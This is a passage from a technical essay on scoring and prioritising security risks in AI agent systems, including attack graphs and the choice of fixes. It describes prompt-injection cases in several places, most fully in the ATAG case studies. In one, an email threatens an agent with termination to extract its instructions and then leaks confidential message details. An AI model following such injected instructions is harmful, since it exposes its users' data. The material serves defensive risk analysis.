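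A factor can also move a threat across a threshold, and many companies act on thresholds. For instance, they may repair "high" weaknesses within a month and leave "low" ones for later. OWASP recommends closer review and testing for agents in higher risk classes. In one of its examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant over many conversations. The weakness has a CVSS score of 2.1 (low), but the agent factors raise it to 7.1 (high).

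Figures from Hossain and colleagues show that the chain rating alone can raise a score from low to medium. Skills that expose data have an average CVSS score of 1.84, which is low. Their average ratings on the five dimensions give a Skill Agentic Risk Score of about 5.1, which is medium. With a chain rating of 0, the Skill Agentic Risk Score would have been 3.8, which is low.

A factor used this way only needs to be roughly right, as long as crossing the threshold leads to a closer look and not directly to an expensive repair. With c = 1, prompt injection in the email assistant goes from 2 (low) to 4 (medium) on the matrix. If the company investigates every medium threat, somebody will examine the injection and may discover what it can lead to. The method fails if too many threats cross the threshold. Seven of OWASP's ten examples are critical after the adjustment, so a company with a similar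 list would need another way to decide which critical threat to look at first.

### Arithmetic on ratings

All of these formulas do arithmetic on ratings whose steps may not be equal. In the Skill Agentic Risk Score, for example, each step in the chain rating from 0 to 3 adds 0.74 points to the score, but the instructions describe the extra risk at level 1 as negligible and level 3 as a force multiplier. By those descriptions, going from 0 to 1 should raise the score much less than going from 2 to 3.

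OWASP warns that the step from 5 to 6 on its scale does not mean the same as the step from 9 to 10, and it tells teams not to average scores across findings. The warning also applies to the formula itself, which treats 10 − CVSS as a distance and adds a percentage of that distance to the CVSS score. If a point near the top of the scale means something different from a point in the middle, 60% of the distance has no fixed meaning.

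OWASP's answer is to rely on the severity bands and ignore small differences within them. This is sensible but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same arithmetic determines each threat's band. OWASP says the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 is still meaningful because it crosses the line between medium and high, but a slightly different formula could put both threats in the same band.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using their score mainly to rank skills, and Karim and colleagues say their numbers support only comparisons. But a ranking can also be wrong if the steps between rating levels are unequal. A skill with several mild ratings can then outrank one with a single extreme rating, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether it should.

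### Counting the same harm twice

A cascade factor can also count harm already in the impact rating. In OWASP's cascading-failure example, the first agent only passes the message on, and most of the damage happens in downstream agents. The CVSS score of 7.1 already includes this damage, because the assessor set two of the ratings for harm to other systems to high. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools and communication with other agents. The assessor then gives the maximum score for interaction with other agents, partly because of the same damage.

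In principle, one rating measures how much harm occurs, and the other measures how much the agent's design makes harm more likely or harder to stop. Assessors may find it hard to keep the two separate in practice. In OWASP's example, the overlap has little effect because the multi-agent factor adds less than 0.3 of a point, but the same overlap would matter more with a larger factor.

Hossain and colleagues lower the weight of data sensitivity and irreversibility from 2 to 1.5 because these factors tend to rise and fall with CVSS impact ratings and might repeat them. This reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. How far harm can reach and how well a skill combines with others also overlap, and both have a weight of 2. An attack that spreads from one organisation to the next could earn the top rating for both.

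FRIESA-K has an explicit rule against double counting. Severity covers only the final harm, while amplification covers how the failure spreads before that. Factors that make attacks more likely or more harmful go in the numerator, and those that make attacks harder or speed up recovery go in the denominator, under K.

The email assistant example shows why such a rule is useful. For the sequence from prompt injection to stolen files, the likelihood terms come to 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 a year and the final loss is $1 million. With no safeguards and no amplification, the risk is $120,000 a year. An assessor who doubled this to $240,000 "because the injection leads to document theft" would count the theft twice, since the $1 million already measures that harm.

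Even with the rule, the assessor has to decide what amplification still covers. In the warehouse example, Karim and colleagues set it high because delay makes earlier errors more harmful. But if the final harm is a collision and the assessor has already recorded its full severity, it isn't obvious what amplification adds. The rule also applies to only one sequence at a time, so the company could still count the same $120,000 again in a separate row for document theft.

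### Caps and long lists

Capping scores at 10 can hide differences between the worst threats. In MCPThreatHive's example, direct prompt injection has an R of 0.855. The multiplier for attacks on a model's reasoning raises its score to 10.26, which is capped at 10. If the attack also involved chaining, the score would still be 10. Any threat with an R above about 0.87 reaches the cap once the chaining multiplier applies, so the multiplier no longer helps separate the threats a company most needs to rank. A company could avoid this by sorting threats by their uncapped scores and applying the cap only when it reports scores to others.

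*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives a good reason to have a cap somewhere. It proposes a way for banks to rate the risk of AI agents, partly by the tools each agent can use. If a formula adds up points for tools, an agent with many harmless tools can score higher than one with a single dangerous tool. Suppose a lookup tool is worth 1 point and a tool that trades shares with the bank's money is worth 8. A research assistant with 20 lookup tools then scores 20, while an agent with only the trading tool scores 8.

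Narayanan and Nagaraj sort tools into four classes of severity, give each class a weight, and cap the total. They claim to prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent into a higher risk tier. This should also stop people from changing an agent's rating by adding or splitting tools.

The cap limits how much tools can count compared with an agent's autonomy and the harm it could do, but it doesn't correct the order of the tool scores. With a cap of 10 in the example above, the research assistant still gets 10 and the trading agent 8. Using only the most dangerous tool would correct the order, but it would ignore dangerous combinations, such as one tool that reads private data and another that sends messages to strangers. AIVSS gives tools a single rating, which is at most 1 however long the list of tools.

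### Where the weights come from

None of the weights comes from data on how often one threat leads to another. Shen and colleagues present 1.15 as a default that companies can change, along with every other part of the formula. This makes the platform flexible, but two companies can then score the same threat differently, and a team can adjust the weights until the list matches what it already wanted to fix. OWASP describes its lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as a provisional value that it chose by consensus and expects to revise when users report results. Karim and colleagues say that experts assigned the values in FRIESA-K and that the formula treats the terms in the numerator as independent. If a more reachable system is also easier to exploit, as seems likely, this assumption can bias the result.

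Hossain and colleagues call their weights a design choice and test whether they matter. For skills that poison an agent's memory, the average score is 6.65 with their weights and 6.59 with equal weights. In another example, the score is 8.0 either way. Two examples can't show that the ranking is stable, but their published averages for seven categories of malicious skill suggest that it is, because the categories stay in the same order with equal weights.

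The same averages also suggest that the chain rating adds little to the ranking. It averages between 1.80 and 2.19 in every malicious category, compared with 1.00 for skills with no issue. Removing it from the formula would create two ties among the seven categories but otherwise leave their order unchanged. Hossain and colleagues take the uniformly high ratings as confirmation that all malicious skills contribute to chains. Another possible explanation is that a language model gives a high chain rating to anything it classifies as suspicious. In either case, the rating helps separate dangerous skills from harmless ones but is little help in deciding which dangerous skill to remove first, although individual skills could differ more than the averages show.

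The choice of assessor affects the score far more than the weights do. Hossain and colleagues had four language models score the same set of skills, and the models' average scores ranged from 1.74 to 5.57. Companies would do better to check whether two assessors give the same threat the same rating before arguing about whether chaining deserves a weight of 1.5 or 2.

### What one number leaves out

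A single number per threat also can't show which other threat that threat makes more likely. If the email assistant's register gives prompt injection a cascade factor of 19, the company can see that stopping injections is valuable, but not that the value comes from preventing document theft. It could therefore miss the option of breaking the link between injection and theft, which saves $114,000 a year without stopping any injections. The factor would also go out of date without warning. If the company moved its confidential files out of the assistant's reach for some other reason, the correct value of c would fall to 0, but nothing in the row for prompt injection would show that it needed changing.

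OWASP partly addresses this by considering the ten ratings as well as the total. If the agent factors account for most of a score, it advises limiting the agent, for instance by restricting its tools or requiring human approval, instead of only repairing the original flaw. For the email assistant, a high rating for tools would roughly indicate the problem, but wouldn't identify the confidential files in particular. Hossain and colleagues publish their score alongside the CVSS score for a similar reason. A skill that scores low on CVSS and high on their scale is probably dangerous because of what it can make an agent do, and a combined number would hide this.

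MCPThreatHive records links between threats, but outside the score. It stores threats and tools in a network diagram with "chains into" connections, and a user can ask which tools an attacker could reach from a given starting point. Shen and colleagues tested the platform on a known incident from 2025, in which hidden instructions in a public code repository made an agent take access tokens from a private one. The platform correctly identified both stages and the connection between them. The test covered only classification, on a single case, and did not use the 1.15 multiplier.

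Narayanan and Nagaraj also keep links out of an agent's basic risk score. Their system records which agents depend on which others, and when one agent fails its safety checks, it blocks every agent that relies on the failed one, directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six dependent agents and left the other ten running. The rule guarantees this result, so the simulation confirms that the software follows the rule but doesn't show whether the six agents would have done any harm. The rule treats every dependency as equally serious, which is reasonable for deciding what to switch off in an emergency. To decide which link to fix first, a company would also need to know how likely a failure is to spread along each link and how much damage would result.

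## Scoring attack paths instead of single threats

A team can show which threats lead to others by drawing the links between them, then score whole routes through the system. Adding a factor to each threat's score doesn't record these links. An *attack path* is a sequence of steps from an attacker's entry to the final harm, and an *attack graph* is a diagram of all known attack paths through a system. Researchers have drawn attack graphs of ordinary computer networks for more than twenty years, and some now draw them for AI agents.

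### An attack graph for the email assistant

The email assistant's worst outcome is the loss of confidential files (threat B), so the company can start there and work backwards. Files leave the company if the assistant sends them to an outsider, and it can send only files it has opened. It opens confidential files because someone with bad intentions told it to, either a stranger using a prompt injection (threat A) or an employee asking for files they have no right to see.

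This small graph has two paths to the same harm. The stranger's path has three steps:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| 1. The assistant follows instructions hidden in a stranger's email | 0.30 |
| 2. It opens confidential files | 0.50 |
| 3. It sends them to the stranger | 0.80 |

By the *chain rule* of probability, the chance that every step happens is the product of each step's probability given all the earlier ones:

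P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) = 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.12.

If a successful attack causes a loss of $1 million, the path's expected loss is $120,000 a year. The probabilities of the last two steps multiply to 0.40, the figure used for the link between A and B in the earlier calculation. Splitting that link into two steps shows where a safeguard would act. If requiring staff to approve outgoing attachments cut the third probability from 0.80 to 0.08, the path's expected loss would fall to $12,000 a year.

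The employee's path adds 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014, counting only years without a prompt injection. The overall likelihood of B is again 0.134.

Combining paths needs some care because paths in an attack graph often share a step, so they aren't independent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much harm AI adds to cybercrime. For an attacker who can get in by either of two routes, with probabilities p and q, it calculates the chance of a break-in as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). This assumes independence, as does Sharma and colleagues' formula for compromised agents.

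Suppose a stranger who controls the assistant could get files out by email or through a calendar invitation, and each method works 40% of the time, independently of the other. Each path has a probability of 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, so the formula gives 1 − 0.88² = 0.226. But the paths aren't independent, because both begin with the same injection, which happens in 30% of years. The correct figure is 0.30 × (1 − 0.60²) = 0.192.

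### When one skill serves several steps

The chain rule works only with conditional probabilities. If the company multiplied the stand-alone likelihoods of A and B, it would get 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, a twentieth of the correct 0.12.

A company can make a similar mistake even after testing every step. Suppose a path has three steps, and each requires a message that tricks the model. One attacker in five is skilled and succeeds at any step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. If testers measure each step separately across all attackers, they find the same success rate every time, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.26³, or 1.8%. But the share of attackers who complete all three steps is

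0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 14.7%,

about eight times as high. The correct conditional probabilities are 26%, 65% and 86%. They rise along the path because an attacker who has passed the first step is probably one of the skilled ones.

The same thing happens if several steps depend on one weakness in the model, since a wording that works at one step will probably work at the next. Attackers also learn from failed attempts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phishing, where the failure of the first 100 attempts informs the next one. A risk model that treats attempts as independent, with the same odds of success each time, will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

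Anterola and colleagues define the probability of each phase of an attack as conditional on the earlier phases, so their formula for the probability of a path is exact. However, they say that they neglect correlation between phases and that their inputs are illustrative. If someone estimates each phase's probability without considering the earlier phases, the formula can still give a result that is much too low.

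### How ATAG builds a graph of an AI application

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that builds attack graphs for applications made of several AI agents. It is built on MulVAL, an open-source program that uses facts about a system and rules about attacks to work out what an attacker could achieve.

The first of ATAG's four stages turns a description of the application into a list of agents, the connections between them, and their contacts with the outside world. The second looks up the known weaknesses of each agent's language model. No standard catalogue existed, so the team started one, which had 44 records covering 37 model versions. The records came from three papers and the team's own attacks, and they include the attack's success rate where possible.

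In the third stage, MulVAL applies the rules. For example, one rule makes an agent vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes input from users, its model has a certain weakness, and nothing cleans the input first. Another makes an agent vulnerable to misuse of its powers if it receives messages from an agent that the first rule has marked as vulnerable, its own model has a suitable weakness, and it can reach the internet. MulVAL draws a link wherever the result of one rule is a condition of another, so nobody has to record beforehand that the two weaknesses go together.

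ATAG's last stage scores agents and attack paths. An agent's score is the success rate of attacks on its model multiplied by its number of interactions with other agents, which stands in for impact. For a path, ATAG multiplies the success rates, the scores of earlier steps and a risk score for each rule. It then sorts the paths from highest to lowest score.

Counting interactions is a rough way to measure impact. Suppose one agent only assigns work to four others, and attacks on it succeed half the time. Another exchanges messages with only one agent but can email anyone, and attacks on it succeed 90% of the time. Multiplying interactions by success rate gives scores of 2 and 0.9, even though the second agent could leak the company's secrets. The path score also has no separate term for the severity of the final harm, so a likely path to a trivial harm can rank above a less likely path to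 a disaster.

### ATAG's two case studies

Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications and attacked both. The first was a trip planner with three agents that in turn choose a city, research it and write an itinerary. The attacker slips in a request to favour a certain travel blog. The research agent visits the blog, which contains hidden text recommending a particular "restaurant", and the last agent sends the traveller to a location the attacker chose. ATAG's graph shows this as three linked steps, one for each agent.

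The second application answers email and is close to the running example. A coordinating agent directs four others, which fetch messages, sort them into categories, rank them by urgency and write replies. The attacker first sends an email that threatens the sorting agent with termination unless it reveals its instructions, and the application emails those instructions back. A second email, marked urgent, asks for a list of recent messages with words such as "Confidential" in the subject line. The reply-writing agent searches the mailbox and sends the attacker the subject, sender and first 50 characters of each message.

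The graphs contained every step of both attacks, which shows that an attack graph can represent attacks on AI agents, including one that uses the answer to one email to plan the next. But the team wrote the rules for these scenarios, so this is a weak test of whether ATAG would find an attack the team had not thought of. The case studies also don't test whether the path scores match how often attacks succeed.

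The scores for the email application may be too low because the scoring rule counts one weakness several times. Three of the steps exploit this weakness, which the team calls context ignoring, and all the agents run on the same model, so these steps use the same success rate. The rule also multiplies together several intermediate results that rest on the same first steps. Under the published rules, the success rate for context ignoring enters the final score seven times. If the rate is 80%, it contributes a factor of 0.8⁷, or 0.21. But if a wording that fools the model once fools it every time, the factor should be 0.8. A company that sorts paths by this score will tend to rank long paths through one repeated weakness too low.

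### A severity score that rises with each step

Multiplying probabilities is not the only way to score a path. An independent security researcher, dos Santos (2026), in *Thinking in Graphs*, proposes a *chain severity* score for AI agents that carry out authorised test attacks. It starts with a weakness's CVSS score and follows the shortest path to a critical asset, such as the account that controls a whole network. The score is

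chain severity = CVSS + 2 if the path reaches a critical asset + 0.6 for each high-risk step + 0.3 for each medium-risk step.

Low-risk steps add nothing. A result of 9 or more counts as critical, 7 or more as high and 4 or more as medium. Suppose the weakness that lets strangers instruct the email assistant has a CVSS score of 5.3, and opening the files and sending them out are both high-risk steps. The chain severity is 5.3 + 2 + 1.2 = 8.5, so the weakness moves from medium to high.

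Extra steps raise this score but make the path less likely to succeed. The table starts from the same CVSS score of 5.3 and assumes that each later step succeeds half the time.

| High-risk steps to the critical asset | Chain severity | Probability of completing the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 (high) | 50% |
| 2 | 8.5 (high) | 25% |
| 3 | 9.1 (critical) | 12.5% |
| 4 | 9.7 (critical) | 6.3% |

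The score can penalise a company for improving its security. If the company adds an approval check that the attacker can get round only with another high-risk step, the attack becomes harder, but its score rises by 0.6. A path with more high-risk steps may give the attacker more control by the end, but that would be a reason to count the damage, which the score already does by adding 2 points for reaching the asset.

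In a test on an invented company network, the score raised three weaknesses from medium to critical. One had a CVSS score of 5.9 and was seven links from the critical asset. Another had a CVSS score of 6.8 and was two links away. Both ended up with 9.1 because the steps on the longer path added 1.2 points and those on the shorter path added only 0.3. All five weaknesses in the published results were rated critical, so a team can't use the severity bands to decide which to repair first.

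The shortest path is also not always the most likely to succeed. A two-step path succeeds 1% of the time if each step has a 10% chance, while a four-step path succeeds 41% of the time if each step has an 80% chance. As an alternative, dos Santos suggests using the path on which the attacker is least likely to be noticed.

He describes the score as a signal for ranking, not a probability, and the constants as a policy choice. Within those limits, it helps find modest weaknesses that lead to serious consequences, which a list sorted by CVSS would rank low. It doesn't require success rates, so a team can apply it as soon as it has a graph. But the team can't add the scores together or compare them with the price of a repair. For that, it would have to estimate the probability of each path and the loss at its end.

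The score also ignores, by design, every weakness that the testers have not confirmed, which keeps false alarms out of the results. However, this excludes one of the ten findings in the test, a suspected weakness with a confidence of 40%. A company using expected loss would count a 40% chance of an open path to a $1 million loss as a substantial risk.

### Adding shared causes to a graph

An attack graph shows how one step leads to another, but the customer chatbot and the email assistant can also fail together because they use the same language model. Touzet and colleagues recommend two techniques for this kind of dependence.

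A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each node is an event and each arrow shows that the probability of one event depends on another. Every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. To include a shared cause, the company adds a node for it and draws an arrow to each system it affects. The attackers' skill in the earlier example could be a node with an arrow to each of the three steps.

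For instance, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody publishes a wording that defeats the shared model. If that happens, attackers compromise each product with a probability of 80%. Otherwise the probability is 5%, and in either case the two products fail independently of each other. Each product's overall likelihood of compromise is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%,

and the chance that attackers compromise both in the same year is

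0.10 × 0.80² + 0.90 × 0.05² = 6.6%.

If the company had assumed independence, it would have calculated 0.125², or 1.6%. The network is more flexible than the beta-factor model described earlier, because the shared cause doesn't have to defeat every system it affects.

The company can also use the network to update its estimates. If it learns that attackers have compromised the chatbot, the chance that a working wording is in circulation rises from 10% to 64%, and the assistant's chance of compromise rises from 12.5% to 53%. But preventing attacks on only the chatbot would leave the assistant's chance at 12.5%, because the network has no arrow between the two products. Repairing the model so that no such wording works would lower both products' chances of compromise to 5%.

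A *copula* is a function that combines the separate probabilities of two or more quantities into a joint probability, without any claim about what causes what. For two quantities X and Y, it is the function C for which

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(P(X ≤ x), P(Y ≤ y)).

In the example, each product has an 87.5% chance of getting through the year safely. If they were independent, the chance of both doing so would be 0.875² = 76.6%. With the shared model it is 81.6%, so C(0.875, 0.875) = 0.816. For events that either happen or don't, the copula therefore adds only this one number. It is more useful for losses of varying size, where it can describe whether the largest losses tend to come in the same year.

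If the probabilities were the same, the company would get the same copula whether the products shared a flawed model or attackers who broke into one could use it to reach the other. The copula may be enough for an insurer deciding how much money to hold in reserve, but a company deciding what to repair also needs to know the causes.

Both techniques rely on choices that are hard to check. Touzet and colleagues warn that the arrows in a Bayesian network are a strong assumption, and that picking a suitable copula takes advanced mathematics. A Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so representing two agents that can each corrupt the other requires a more complicated model, for example one with separate nodes for each hour.

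### How rankings change when risk spreads: RIPA

*Risk impact pathway analysis (RIPA)* (Faraji, Mouratidis and Al Zakwani, 2026) shows how much a ranking can change when scores include links between components. The study examined 21 software components used by LAMAD, an Omani company that makes AI-based measuring systems for oil and gas wells. The researchers gave each component an initial risk score based on its known weaknesses and likely attacks, then calculated how much risk it receives from the components it depends on.

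The risk that component i passes to component j is

total risk of i × (1 − resilience of i) × (1 − resilience of j) × strength of the link × criticality of j.

Resilience measures how well a component withstands and recovers from trouble, and criticality measures how important it is to the whole system. A component's total risk is its initial risk plus the risk it receives from other components. Because some components pass risk to each other, the calculation is repeated until the totals stop changing.

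| Component | Initial risk | Total risk | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual flow meter | 79.7 | 91.8 | 6 | 1 |
| Real-time data service | 80.1 | 84.8 | 5 | 2 |
| Database server | 81.2 | 83.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Visualisation service | 82.4 | 82.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Scheduler | 82.5 | 82.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Live well data | 82.1 | 82.1 | 3 | 6 |
| Metering analytics | 55.7 | 65.3 | 15 | 11 |

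The calculation replaced all three of the top-ranked components, but the same seven components made up the top seven before and after. The initial scores of the top six were within three points of each other, so a small adjustment could reorder them. Most of the 21 components gained less than one point. Counting the links therefore changes which components a company would protect if it can protect only three, but not if it can protect seven.

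These totals raise the scores of components that receive risk, but not of those that pass it on. The scheduler feeds the three components whose scores rose most, but its own score did not change, so it fell from first place to fifth. In the email assistant, the same method would raise the score for document theft but not for prompt injection. RIPA's total is closer to a measure of a threat's overall likelihood than of the value of fixing it.

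Faraji and colleagues therefore score attack paths as well as single threats. Their main formula multiplies the risk passed along each link, while their algorithm takes an average. The choice affects the ranking because a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every extra link, while an average does not. Their highest-scoring path runs through four components and ends at the real-time data service.

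They report that choosing which components to protect with RIPA reduced total risk by 78% more than choosing by initial risk, when both methods protected the same number of components and improved each by the same amount. However, this was a simulation, and they measured success by RIPA's own measure of total risk. A method that picks components because they matter in a model should do well when its results are measured with the same model. The result shows that the two rankings lead to different choices, but not that attacks would do less damage.

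They also report that improving resilience reduces risk about twice as much as comparable changes elsewhere, but most of that difference comes from the sizes of the changes they compared. For the metering analytics component, they raised resilience from 68% to 95%, which cuts the factor (1 − resilience) by 84%. They compared this with lowering criticality from 0.85 to 0.45, a cut of 47%, and with halving the strength of the links.

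### Missing links, large graphs and unknown paths

All these methods depend on knowing how weaknesses link together. Public catalogues of software weaknesses describe them one at a time, and most of the attack papers considered by Gandhi and colleagues tested models alone, not inside agents. A success rate from such a test is closer to a stand-alone likelihood than to the conditional probability needed to score a path. Dos Santos wrote the graph for his own test by hand, and he considers the main unsolved problem to be getting an AI agent to build one reliably from the output of security tools.

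A company can still draw many links from what it knows about its own system. For example, it knows which files the assistant can open and whom the assistant can email, even if no catalogue connects the two. Where probabilities are missing, Touzet and colleagues suggest asking several experts for estimates under a formal procedure that limits bias, and recording ranges instead of single numbers.

Errors in the estimates for each step multiply along a path. Suppose experts estimate the probabilities of the three steps in the email path at 0.20–0.40, 0.30–0.70 and 0.60–0.90. The path's probability could be anywhere from 0.036 to 0.252, a sevenfold range. Even with the lowest estimate for every step, stopping prompt injection would be worth $36,000 a year, more than the $25,000 from a cap on usage costs.

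Some methods are harder to apply to large systems than others. If an application has five layers of four agents, and each agent can pass work to any agent in the next layer, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 routes through it. ATAG lists every path and leaves larger applications to future work. Its case studies had three and five agents. In a Bayesian network, an event with ten possible causes needs a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities unless the company makes simplifying assumptions.

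However, a company rarely needs the whole graph. It can start with a few harms it could not tolerate, work backwards, and stop after a fixed number of steps. RIPA limits the length of the paths it lists, and the chain severity score uses only the shortest one. With such limits, a company may miss a path that is long but easy.

For AI agents, the graph can change from one task to the next, and a graph of the intended workflow would leave out unplanned tool calls. Faraji and colleagues propose recalculating whenever monitoring software reports a new component, and they expect dependencies to change over weeks or months. This approach suits an oil company's software better than an agent that can call a new combination of tools within a minute.

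The company could instead draw every link that the agents' permissions allow, even those nobody expects the agents to use. If the assistant can open the payroll folder, the graph includes that step. This approach covers links that form during use, provided the agents can't change their own permissions. It also produces a larger graph with many unlikely paths, so the company would need probabilities to tell which paths matter.

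Finally, a path that nobody has thought of gets no score, which has the same effect on a sum of expected losses as a score of zero. Lists of single threats have this problem too, but a detailed diagram may look more complete than it is. A partial remedy is to include a general allowance for other routes. In the email assistant, the 0.02 likelihood of document misuse without a prompt injection can be this allowance if the company sets it high enough to cover more than dishonest employees. The allowance corrects the total for routes missing from the graph, but it doesn't help the company find them.

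## Choosing a set of fixes instead of the top of a list

A team that knows the exact value of every fix can still spend its money badly if it buys fixes from the top of a list, because each value is calculated as if the team made no other fix. When the team makes several, their savings may overlap, or one fix may achieve little without another.

### The two best fixes are not the best pair

For the email assistant, preventing the misuse of document access (B) would save $134,000 a year, stopping prompt injection (A) would save $120,000, and capping usage costs (C) would save $25,000. If the company can afford two fixes and takes the top two, it buys B and A. But $114,000 of A's value comes from document thefts that B already prevents, so A adds only $6,000.

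| Pair of fixes | Sum of the separate values | Actual yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| B and A | $254,000 | $140,000 |
| A and C | $145,000 | $145,000 |
| B and C | $159,000 | $159,000 |

The top two fixes on the list make the worst of the three pairs.

The original ranking, which ignored the link between A and B, was C, B, A. A company that followed it and could afford two fixes would buy C and B. This is the best pair, but only by luck, because the ranking puts A last only by overlooking most of the harm A leads to. With money for one fix, the company would buy C and save $25,000 when it could have saved $134,000.

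### Cox's argument against ranked lists

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, makes a broader case against ranking than his paper on risk matrices did. He compares two common pieces of advice. One is to choose the set of fixes that brings the greatest benefit. The other is to give each fix a priority and work down the list until the money runs out. He argues that they conflict, for the following reasons:

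1. The owner can't afford every fix and wants the set with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, measured by the owner's own preferences.
2. Nobody knows in advance exactly how much each fix will reduce risk.
3. The reductions are often correlated, so if one fix disappoints, others may disappoint too.
4. The value of a set therefore depends on which fixes the owner combines.
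5. A priority score describes one fix at a time and leaves the correlations out.

A team that works down the list will therefore often miss the best set of fixes. Cox applies this conclusion to systems for rating software weaknesses and to business risk matrices, among others. He recommends *portfolio optimisation*, which means comparing whole sets, as an investor compares combinations of shares.

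For example, suppose a company can afford two of three fixes: installing an AI filter on its email assistant, installing the same filter on its chatbot, and having staff approve certain actions. The filter has a 60% chance of working on both products, which would save $100,000 on each, and a 40% chance of working on neither. The approval step has a 55% chance of saving $100,000, whether or not the filter works.

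| Pair of fixes | Expected saving | Chance of saving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters | $120,000 | 40% |
| One filter and the approval step | $115,000 | 18% |

A company that ranks by expected saving buys both filters. If it badly needs at least one fix to work, it would do better with one filter and the approval step. Changing the scores doesn't solve this, because the two equally good filters get the same score, so the approval step must rank above both or below both. If it ranks below them, a company that can afford two fixes buys both filters. If it ranks above them, a company that can afford only one buys the approval step, which is less likely to work than a filter.

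Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because it holds only for some owners. An owner who cares only about the average saving should buy both filters, since correlation doesn't change the expected total. For the email assistant, however, the savings from A and B overlap, so adding them overstates even the average saving. If all fixes cost the same, every owner is worse off buying that pair.

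The argument also shows that a list can lead to a worse choice, but not how much worse. For the email assistant, the difference is $19,000 a year, or 12% of the best possible saving.

### Scoring again after each fix

A simple remedy is to choose the top fix, recalculate the value of the others as if it were in place, and choose again. After the company fixes B, stopping prompt injection is worth $6,000 instead of $120,000, while the usage cap is still worth $25,000. The company therefore chooses the cap and saves $159,000 in total, the most it can save with two fixes.

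Computer scientists call this a *greedy algorithm*, because it takes the best option at each step without looking further ahead. It is fast, and the only new estimates it needs are of the links between threats. A company choosing ten fixes out of 50 would calculate 455 values, whereas checking every possible set of ten would mean calculating about ten billion.

The method works fairly well if fixes only overlap, so that each one saves the same or less once others are in place. If they also cost the same, a standard result in optimisation guarantees at least 63% of the largest possible saving. But the company can still miss the best set. Suppose it can afford two fixes, and two harms each have an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A general filter prevents 60% of both harms, and two specialised fixes each prevent one harm completely. The company buys the general filter first because it saves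 the most, $120,000. Adding a specialised fix then saves another $40,000, for a total of $160,000. The two specialised fixes together would have saved $200,000.

### When fixes work only together

Scoring again can do much worse if an attacker has two routes to the same harm. Suppose another company's assistant reads email and shared documents, and a thief could hide instructions in either. A thief targets the company in 12% of years and tries both routes. Each works 90% of the time, independently of the other, and a theft costs $1 million.

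At least one route works 99% of the time, so the expected loss is $118,800 a year. If the company closes only the email route, the thief still succeeds 90% of the time through documents, so the expected loss falls by just $10,800, to $108,000. Closing both routes saves the full $118,800. The company could also cap its usage costs, which would save $25,000.

| Money for | Choice by scoring again | Saving | Best choice | Saving |
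|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fix | Usage cap | $25,000 | Usage cap | $25,000 |
| Two fixes | Usage cap and one route | $35,800 | Both routes | $118,800 |
| Three fixes | All three | $143,800 | All three | $143,800 |

With money for two fixes, the company makes its mistake at the first step, when it picks the cap because closing either route alone looks less useful. The cap is the best single fix but isn't part of the best pair, so no ranked list can give the right answer for both a one-fix and a two-fix budget.

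A ranked list assumes that the best set of six actions is the best set of five plus one more, although the two sets may have nothing in common (Brown and colleagues, 2006, quoted in Morton's *My Approach to Research*). An example from Morton helps explain why organisations use lists anyway. Each year, risk managers at a nuclear plant in Texas rank about 50 projects out of 600 for the plant's owners, and the funding cut-off can move during the year. When it does, everyone knows from the list which project to add or drop. A team could instead present several sets, one for each likely budget.

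If there are few possible fixes, a company can compare every set. With 20 possible fixes and money for five, there are 15,504 sets, which a computer can check quickly if it has the attack graph. For longer lists, the company could enter "close both routes" as one item with the combined cost. In the example, this item saves $59,400 for each fix it contains, more than the usage cap saves. The company could also look for a step that every route passes through, such as the assistant opening confidential files. Blocking that step stops the theft wherever the thief hid the instructions.

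Software can also search for good sets of fixes. *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019) describes a program that looks for the set of security measures, and the place in the network to install each one, that reduces risk the most within a budget. It uses A*, a search method that builds up many partial plans and keeps extending the one that looks best. The plans tend to block attack paths near their start, and they include several defences against the same weakness if the budget allows. The program leaves out measures that conflict with the organisation's policies, such as blocking a connection that a legitimate service needs.

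If the graph left out the document route, closing the email route would appear to save $108,000 instead of $10,800, and the company would buy that fix first.

### Attackers who respond to the defences

The calculations so far assume that a fix doesn't change what attackers try next. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, questions this assumption in methods for protecting American infrastructure from terrorists. In the formula, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. The formula is therefore likelihood times impact, with likelihood split into two parts.

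Cox argues that assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents can give mistaken results, because those opponents adapt to what they learn. He recommends a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible set of defences, then chooses a set with those responses in mind.

Suppose the company stops prompt injection by email, but a share *s* of the blocked attackers find another, equally effective way to instruct the email assistant. The fix then saves $120,000 × (1 − *s*). If *s* is above about 79%, the fix is worth less than the usage cap. Preventing the misuse of document access is a safer choice because it works however the instructions arrive, although a thief might then look for something else to steal.

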